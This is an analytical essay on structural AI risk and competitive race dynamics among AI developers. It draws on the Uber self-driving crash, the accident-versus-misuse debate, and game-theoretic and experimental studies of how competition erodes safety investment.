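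In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how organisations become unsafe over time as managers look for ways to cut costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Each change makes sense to the person who makes it, and causes no harm while other defences are in place. Together, the changes move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, and nobody can see exactly where that limit is. Uber's decision to combine two jobs fits this pattern. The company had given its operators a tablet that made it easier to take notes, so one person could apparently do the work of two. But that person now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice them using a phone.

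In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart after take-off in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Those shuttles came back safely, so the engineers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. NASA was short of money and had promised a demanding schedule, and its staff made decisions that seemed normal in those conditions. Vaughan did not think the launch was mainly the work of managers who knowingly broke the rules.

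Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this kind of explanation into a method. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Legislators set limits for regulators, regulators for companies, managers for operators, and operators for machines, and people at each level need information from the level below to know whether the limits are working. An investigator using this method looks for missing limits and missing information at every level. In Tempe, much of both was missing. Arizona did not ask how Uber supervised its operators, and Uber's supervisors seldom watched the recordings they had.

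Zwetsloot and Dafoe's contrast does not fit this research well. It better fits much of the early writing on AI accidents, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose list of problems does not include a company removing the second operator. For risks where structure affects AI, a good accident investigator would already take largely the same view as the structural perspective.

### Known and neglected risks

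Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, e-mailed its leaders to warn them of frequent accidents, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). He also complained that some operators seemed to lack proper training or vetting, and proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018). Given these warnings, it seems strange to call the crash an "accident", as we would a lightning strike.

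Krueger made this point about AI in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable, when it may be an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough, and that the word lets developers and others avoid blame. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from somewhat selfish people who will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

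He illustrates the gap with a slide, adapted from one by Henry Ashton, about degrees of fault in law. Four drivers who each kill a pedestrian show roughly how such a scale works:

- The first driver aims at the pedestrian, which is intent.
- The second races through a crowded street, knows that somebody could die, and carries on. This is recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk.
- The third is looking at a phone and misses a red light. A reasonable driver would have noticed the danger, so this is negligence.
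- The fourth is driving carefully when a tyre bursts because of a hidden defect. This is an accident in the narrow sense.

Sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves no obvious place for reckless and negligent drivers. How culpable Uber's managers were would depend on what they knew and what they could reasonably have done in the days between the e-mail and the crash.

In a reply to Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AI safety, defended the word "accident". He thinks that when a product fails, calling it an accident leads people to blame the company that made it. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. Shah thinks "structural" sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk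 of accidents leads people to think that AI developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, did not see why calling something an "accident" would absolve anyone. If a driver shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, we can call the crash an accident and still blame him. Byrnes also wanted to keep a word for cases where an AI system does something its designers never wanted. He finds that newcomers often assume warnings about AI are about villains, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. But the two agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover everything. Byrnes gave the example of two countries whose AI systems fight a war that kills all of humanity in the crossfire. Each system is trying to win, as its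 designers wanted, and neither country has to be a bad actor.

Some of this dispute is about the word "accident". In aviation and industry, people use it even for losses that investigators later blame on somebody, while some people in road safety have begun to avoid it because it seems to excuse bad driving. Krueger's more useful criticism is that a risk can be well known and still go unaddressed.

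But the cause can be structural even if Uber's managers were negligent. They were negligent if they fell short of what a reasonable manager would have done, whereas the cause was structural if other managers in their position would probably have done the same.

### What one developer can change

The arithmetic of the skiers and the avalanche also applies to AI developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a certain disaster. The probability that at least one causes it is 65%. If one developer closes down, the probability falls to 61%, but if the other nine take over its work and the associated risk, it returns to 65%.

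This seems to be a clear case of structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion. Suppose instead that nine careful developers have a 1% chance each and the tenth has a 60% chance. The total risk is 63%, almost the same as before, but shutting down the tenth developer cuts it to about 9%, as long as nobody takes its place. So the number of developers and the total risk aren't enough to tell us whether the criterion applies. We also need to know how unevenly the risk is spread.

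In the original example, one developer that halves its own risk to 5% lowers the total risk from 65% to 63%, while a rule that makes all ten do so lowers it to 40%. This is a good argument for the rule, but it does little to excuse a developer that fails to reduce its own risk. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, closing one of the ten developers without replacing it would save about 39 lives on average. A company that caused 39 deaths would not normally be excused because the national total had hardly changed.

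Some harms would happen even if any one contributor had done nothing. If ten factories discharge waste into a river, and the waste from any six is enough to kill the fish, each owner can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without his waste. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined, because it has more than enough causes. If that excused each owner, nobody would be responsible for the dead fish, even though the ten owners together killed them.

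A developer who says that a rival would have done the same work is making a similar excuse, but on weaker evidence. The other factories are already discharging waste, whereas the developer is only predicting what the rival would have done, and would like that prediction to be true.

### Who is responsible

At a staff meeting after the crash, Khosrowshahi admitted several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. It is less clear whom "we" included. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, so criminal punishment fell on the last person in the chain of causes. The NTSB had examined much earlier causes, but it does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

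In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson thought that holding the person at the top responsible for everything, or holding the whole organisation responsible, loses sight of what individuals did. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew, and how free they were to act differently. He also did not accept "somebody else would have done it" as a sufficient excuse. On this view, the people who removed the second operator and those who left the recordings unwatched can each bear part of the responsibility for Herzberg's death, while Miller's warning counts in his favour.

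Thompson's approach works when some of the people involved did something wrong. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young considered cases where perhaps no one did. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because of the owner's plans for the building. Sandy cannot afford to live near her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat further away, but cannot pay the deposit of three months' rent. She and her children may become homeless, even though the landlords and everyone else she dealt with followed the law and treated her decently.

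Young calls this structural injustice. She reserves blame and compensation for cases with an identifiable wrongdoer. In a case like Sandy's, the people whose ordinary actions help sustain the housing market are not guilty of what happened to her, but they share a responsibility to change the market, which they can meet only by acting together. Those with more power over the market, or more to gain from it, bear more of that responsibility.

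In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objects that this is too lenient. She argues that if people have a responsibility to change something this year and do nothing, we can blame them for it next year.

Nussbaum's objection matters for AI developers, who often say that they cannot slow down alone. Even if that is true, they can support a rule that also binds their rivals, and a developer that lobbies against such a rule cannot use its absence as an excuse. Similarly, the job seekers at the start of this section did nothing wrong by using AI, but an association of employers bears some responsibility if it could agree on a short standard application form and never tries.

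### What is left of the distinction

A harm like the crash in Tempe can be both an accident and structural, because "accident" describes an event and "structural" describes a kind of cause. Timing does little to distinguish the two, since the causes of a sudden crash can build up for months. Better engineering helps with both, if somebody has a reason to use it. Whether one agent could have prevented a harm is a matter of degree, and the answer can change when we consider a company instead of an employee.

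The difference between structural risks and accidents that holds up best is whether anything failed. Accident research begins with a loss that people notice, such as a crash or an explosion, and works backwards. Investigators went to Tempe because a woman had died there, and they could examine the software, question the operator and trace the decisions that had left the operator alone in the car. In the job market, every program does what its users want, and the harm is an average over thousands of people, most of whom will put it down to bad luck. Nobody is responsible for looking for such a harm, and until someone does, there is nothing to investigate.

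## Why competition can push developers to take more risk

Few people are looking for the harm that AI-written job applications do, but many worry about the development race, the competition to build or release more capable AI first. They fear that competing developers will take risks that none of them would take without rivals, even if every manager and engineer involved would rather be careful.

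The argument has four premises:

- Being first pays, whether in profit, power or prestige.
- Safety costs speed, because time and money spent on it cannot go into faster progress.
- Part of the harm from a failure falls on others, so a developer has too little reason to prevent it.
- No developer can bind its rivals, so one that slows down may simply lose to one that does not.

Under these conditions, a careful developer bears the burden of its caution alone, shares the benefit with everyone else, and may lose to a less careful competitor.

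All four premises need some qualification. It is uncertain how much the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, would gain over the next one. Customers can switch to a later model, and later developers can learn from the first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that people may overestimate the upside of racing. But the argument still holds if companies only believe the upside is large, because a company that overestimates it will race as hard as one that is right about it.

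People often assert without argument that safety work slows AI development. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls developing AGI without regard for its safety "faster and easier". This is plausible where safety work and capability work compete for the same resources, since a chip running a safety test cannot train a stronger model at the same time. But some safety work also improves the product. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of one model of the race, notes that developers have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world.

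A developer has some reason to avoid harming others, because a large enough catastrophe would ruin the developer too, but it has less to lose than everyone put together.

Developers can also make promises to each other, but these are hard to enforce. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI. A private agreement between competitors to slow down might also raise antitrust questions.

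### Does competition reward safety?

In 2020, Dafoe wrote that intense competition pushes people to cut corners on safety when safety trades off against performance, and that any other value that gets in the way of winning can also suffer. One reader objected that competition often improves safety, since many customers will pay more for a safe car or a safe product for their baby, and companies advertise safety to attract them. The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought this was ultimately due to externalities, and argued that AGI safety would not be a big problem if AGI threatened only its developers and their customers.

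Carmakers took decades to include seat belts by default. One explanation is that buyers didn't want them, since only 2% of Ford's customers took the $27 option. This defends the carmakers better than it defends relying on the market for safety. If buyers of AI systems are just as indifferent to safety, competition will push developers to provide what buyers want instead.

Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than the safety of customers. He agreed that competition encourages safety where safety helps a company win. He therefore suggested thinking of "safety" as what remains after setting aside everything that also improves performance. A developer will fix a model that invents legal cases, because lawyers would stop paying for it, but the developer has less commercial reason to find out whether the model would help someone culture a virus.

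This definition makes it nearly a tautology that competition neglects safety, because Dafoe has removed the parts of safety that competition rewards. The important question is how much of safety remains. He doesn't estimate this, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of risk.

Dafoe also argued that a race can harm its competitors even if it harms no one else. He compared it to an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and the one that accepts the larger loss wins. If A were known to accept a loss of 6, B would accept 6.1, so neither can settle on a fixed number. In equilibrium, each picks a loss at random between 0 and 10. Each loses 5 on average and wins the prize half the time, so its expected net gain is zero. If they had tossed a coin for the prize instead, each would have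 expected to gain 5. Nobody outside the auction loses anything. The externality, as Dafoe put it, is that whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the other's.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) model a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, though in their model risk-takers endanger only themselves. Two players repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps and earns more immediately. Each unsafe choice adds to a player's own risk of a setback if they win or tie. They built the model to interpret an experiment with human players, and let strategies that earn more spread through a simulated population. When the setback risk was capped at 10%, the most successful strategy was to be unsafe every time. With a cap of 60%, it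 was better to start unsafe and then respond to the opponent's last move, and with a cap of 90%, to start safe and then respond.

People can race even when they bear all the risk themselves, as Dafoe said, but they will be careful if that risk is large enough. If this carries over to AI, regulators can add least where developers already have a lot to lose. Using an earlier model, Han and others (2020) showed how the advantage of moving first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even though it makes harm more likely. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, later models in the same tradition show that regulation and other incentives can change how common unsafe behaviour is.

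### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

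A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds being beaten. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by *d* (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is also its expected payoff. If the rival lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore prefers to undercut the leader when

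*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can afford safety of *d*/*e*, capped at 1, before the rival prefers to take the lead by being more reckless.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. To win, the rival would have to lower its own safety level to 0.05, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.05. Letting the leader win gives the rival a 25% chance of an outcome worth 0.2, for the same expected payoff of 0.05, so the rival gains nothing by taking the greater risk. If the enmity is 0.4 with the same lead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

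The two teams might reach such a result by small steps, each taken for a good reason, even though neither wants to end up there. Suppose that enmity is again at the higher level and both teams begin with total safety. The leader wins and gets 1, while the rival gets 0.2. But the rival could cut its safety to 0.79 and win, which would raise its expected payoff to 0.79. The leader can win again by cutting its own safety to 0.98, which does not seem reckless. The rival then cuts a little more, and the two continue until the leader's safety is at 0.25 and the rival's is at 0.05. Those are also their expected payoffs, a quarter of what each would have had if both had stayed completely safe.

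In this model, teams race only because they care which team wins. If the enmity is 0, every team chooses total safety, because it gains nothing else from speed. A real company might also hurry because it wants revenue sooner or has impatient investors.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes who wins. Dafoe similarly argued that extra effort does little in a lottery or when one competitor is far ahead, and that the pressure to try harder is strongest when competitors are evenly matched.

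More teams usually mean more danger. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team with safety level *s* cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/µ, where µ is the importance of capability relative to safety. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, where *e* is how strongly it objects to another team winning. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* among *n* teams, the cut raises the chance of disaster by *x*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each of the five teams is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous.

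As an exception, adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only teams that know they are weak then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues write that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. The body of the paper is more qualified. These are the risks of disaster for two teams, worked out from its formulas:

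| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. In the bottom row, where enmity is low, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. If a team knows it is comfortably ahead, it can be careful and still expect to win, but it can't if it knows the race is close.

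Each team in this model chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond to what it learns about a rival. The model therefore does not show that AI companies should keep their progress secret. Later researchers have relaxed some of its assumptions. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race that unfolds over time, in which competitors can learn more about a risky technology by waiting.

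### When everyone shares the disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competing developers may not be careful with a technology that could ruin all of them. Each developer suffers the same loss from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares moving first with being beaten.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in which every developer loses 100, no matter who built it. If there is no disaster, its builder gains 60. Building it is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, so a developer without rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a developer that stays out still faces the risk of disaster and expects −50, so it would rather be the one that builds it and expect −20. All the developers would prefer that nobody built it, which is worth 0.

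*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above that number, firms race even though they expect to lose by it. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, Dziuda said they do so "because other firms are racing."

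When every firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner, but the same critical number determines whether disaster becomes more or less likely. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources are more likely to reduce the risk when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two or three developers.

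Competitive pressure may help explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about. A rule that applied to all of them would relieve pressure that none can escape alone. These calls may not all be sincere, since established companies may also like rules that keep newcomers out.

The cancellation is exact only if a developer can't change the probability of disaster, which was 50% in the example above no matter who built the AI. If slowing down would make disaster less likely, the leading developer has a selfish reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh ask when that reason is strong enough for it to do so.

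They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* as researchers and institutions learn to handle more capable systems. Only when at least one firm is above the threshold is there a hazard, or chance per unit of time, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α for every unit of its own speed and shrink at a rate β for every unit of its rival's.

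Let *g* be 0.5, α be 2 and β be 1, and assume for simplicity that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms follow the threshold at a speed of 0.5, profits grow at a rate of (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If both race at full speed, profits grow at a rate of 1. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate but exposes the firms to the hazard.

If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer to race, and they cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is between 0.5 and 1, both would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1 in growth to avoid a hazard smaller than 1. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace, as in the stag hunt. If the hazard is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer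 an equilibrium, while pacing still is.

Firms find it easier to cooperate when the technology is more dangerous to them. Faster safety research and patience also help. But the danger here is only to the firms' own profits, so a technology could be safe enough for two companies to race and still be much too dangerous for everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 model. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, one of them can race in secret. When *g* is 0.5, a firm that hides its work for six months will be three months of full-speed development ahead by the time its rival finds out. Pacing fails when the hazard is low, even if the delay is short. It lasts under a moderate hazard only if the delay is short enough, and it can survive any delay if the hazard is high enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working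 inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous if a developer uses it to work out how much safety it must give up to win, but it can also deter developers from breaking an agreement because they know others will notice. Which effect matters more depends on whether there is an agreement to protect and whether the other developers will have time to respond.

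### Separating the reasons to race

Dafoe attributed developers' greater risk-taking to competition itself, whereas the reader who replied to Dafoe pointed to externalities. Gan includes both causes in one model and quantifies them.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. If they go slower, safety researchers have more time to learn before models reach the next, more dangerous level. Gan measures a company's willingness to wait by how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the sum of the hazards over the whole period) for the company to accept it.

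Under a common rule that maximised their total payoff, the three companies would accept a month's delay if it cut the risk of disaster by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the cost of getting their money a month later. A company that decides alone ignores the losses a disaster would cause the other two, so it counts only a third of the hazard it adds and needs a reduction three times as large. This externality adds 0.50 points to the required reduction. Each month gained also improves the company's chance of beating the others to the commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

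Companies with this hurdle spend half of their computing power on capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, so the share of the risk due to the contest depends on which is removed first, even though the contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8 points that racing adds to the hurdle. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain, including the gain from winning, three times the weight. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged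 over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average and the externality for more than half. Dafoe and the reader each identified a large part of the problem, and it is hard to say which part is larger.

Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The calculation therefore shows how large the rewards for winning would have to be for companies to race this hard, not how strong the contest is in reality. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of contest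 in the model makes spending half of the computing power on research an equilibrium.

In the main version of Gan's model, adding companies also speeds up the race. Here Gan assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's hazard is the same however many companies there are. Two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows. If each new company instead adds its own hazard, its rivals may spend less on research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

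A company that slows down alone reduces the risk, but not by much. If one of the three goes as slowly as the common rule would require, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a company that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each company would have anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

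### When the argument fails

The argument that competition increases risk is weakest when one developer is far ahead or when no developer minds losing very much. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety if enmity (how much developers mind a rival winning) is also 0.2. They therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A leader also has to know that it is ahead, because if it overestimates its rivals, it may cut safety precautions unnecessarily.

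The argument that competition increases risk also fails for dangers that buyers notice and care about, such as a model that deletes its customers' files, because competition then pushes developers towards safety.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the claim that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The payoff table near the start of this report assumed that neither side's choice affected the other's, so speed was always worth one point more than care. But if A's care makes B more likely to be careful, A gains two points whenever B switches from speed to care. A should then be careful if doing so raises the probability that B is careful by more than 50 percentage points. An effect that large seems unlikely if A is only setting an example, but it is more plausible if B has promised to match A's choice and can check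 what A does.

Even without promises, selfish developers may slow down if the danger to their own business is high enough and they can see each other's progress in time. But they also have to recognise the danger, which may seem too low to justify waiting if each developer believes its own precautions are better than average.

A race also requires that competitors can keep something from one another. If every company in Gan's model immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each company's research would move all of them forward together. The contest and the externality would both disappear, and the companies would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

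Finally, a government can bind all the competitors at once, but the rule must cover what they compete on. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% but speed is not limited, the companies put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. When the companies also share a limit on speed, it falls to 4%.

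Even without a race, developers would count only their own losses. At the original level of safety spending, the companies under Gan's common rule choose a plan with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

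## Whether AI developers cut safety under competition

Formal models of a race show what developers would do if they had the motives assumed in the models. It is harder to find out whether competition makes real developers less careful, because they may skimp on safety for other reasons.

Suppose a company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to three, a month after a rival releases a better model. The timing is only a correlation. If the head of the company tells staff that they must not fall behind, that is a stated motive, which may be true or may be an excuse for saving money. To show that competition caused the cut, we would need to know that the company would have kept testing for eight weeks without the rival. Researchers can't observe what the company would have done in that case, but they can run experiments in which people compete in a small race and observe how they behave.

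### A race between paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han built the model described in the last section to explain an experiment they ran online in 2024 and 2025. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

The researchers paired the players and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. As in the model, Safe moved a player one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

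A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

These rules strongly tempt players to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points. Even in the 90% group, the chance of losing those points is only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99. If both choose Unsafe every time, they tie again, but each can expect only 7 points in the 90% group and 27 in the 60% group. In the 10% group, each can expect 61, slightly more than if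 both had always chosen Safe.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how that player raced. But from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they played.

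The researchers added the 10% group later because their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which differed statistically significantly from the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the three groups had played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, other personal traits and the pairing of players.

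### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which is enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance in the researchers' preregistered model, which accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

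They also reported that falling behind led players to take more risks. This finding gave the paper its title, but the evidence is thin. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had not, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more Unsafe choices. In a simpler version that ignored these distinctions, players who were behind did not tend to take more risks.

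The rules may also explain part of the pattern. Setbacks happen only to winners, and Unsafe pays more in every round, so a player who is unlikely to win should choose Unsafe even without any wish to catch up. But a real company can face lawsuits over a dangerous product whether or not it leads the market.

Even when a player matched the opponent's last move, that move may not have been the cause. Both players had been responding to each other since the first round, so earlier moves may explain both an Unsafe move and the reply to it. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

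The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Everyone raced under the same competitive rules, with only the risk of a setback varying. More than half of all choices were Unsafe, but we can't tell how many would have been Unsafe without competition, because someone playing alone might also have gambled for the higher payoff.

The results still suggest that people in a race may pay more attention to a rival's last move than to the size of the danger. If AI developers behave the same way, one developer's visible carelessness could spread, and so could its visible care. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas AI developers can also endanger customers and strangers. That might make developers less careful than the players, because other people bear part of the loss. It might also make them more careful, because courts, regulators and employees object more to endangering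 strangers than to a volunteer risking two pounds.

### Playing the head of an AI company

Role-playing games come closer to the situations that company and government leaders face. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have spent several years running one called Intelligence Rising, in which players act as leaders of states and organisations involved in AI, including AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what they learned.

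Over those years, players arrived knowing more and more about the risks of AI, and the organisers found that this moved the games to the harder problems of racing and coordination. It also makes it harder to conclude from the games what real leaders would do. Players who have read about AI races may start one because they think real leaders would.

The organisers also have doubts about how accurately players portrayed their roles. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The organisers could not tell whether confident players were also accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. If somebody playing the head of a Chinese AI company cuts safety to overtake an American rival, this may reflect what Westerners expect of Chinese companies more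 than what those companies would do.

Players of a game like this can see how a race might start and practise getting out of one, but finding out how often real companies give up safety for speed requires studying the companies themselves.

### What companies have written about their rivals

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, publish policies describing the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Two of these policies explicitly make some precautions depend on what other developers do.

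OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and models at the more dangerous Critical level must also have them during development.

One clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

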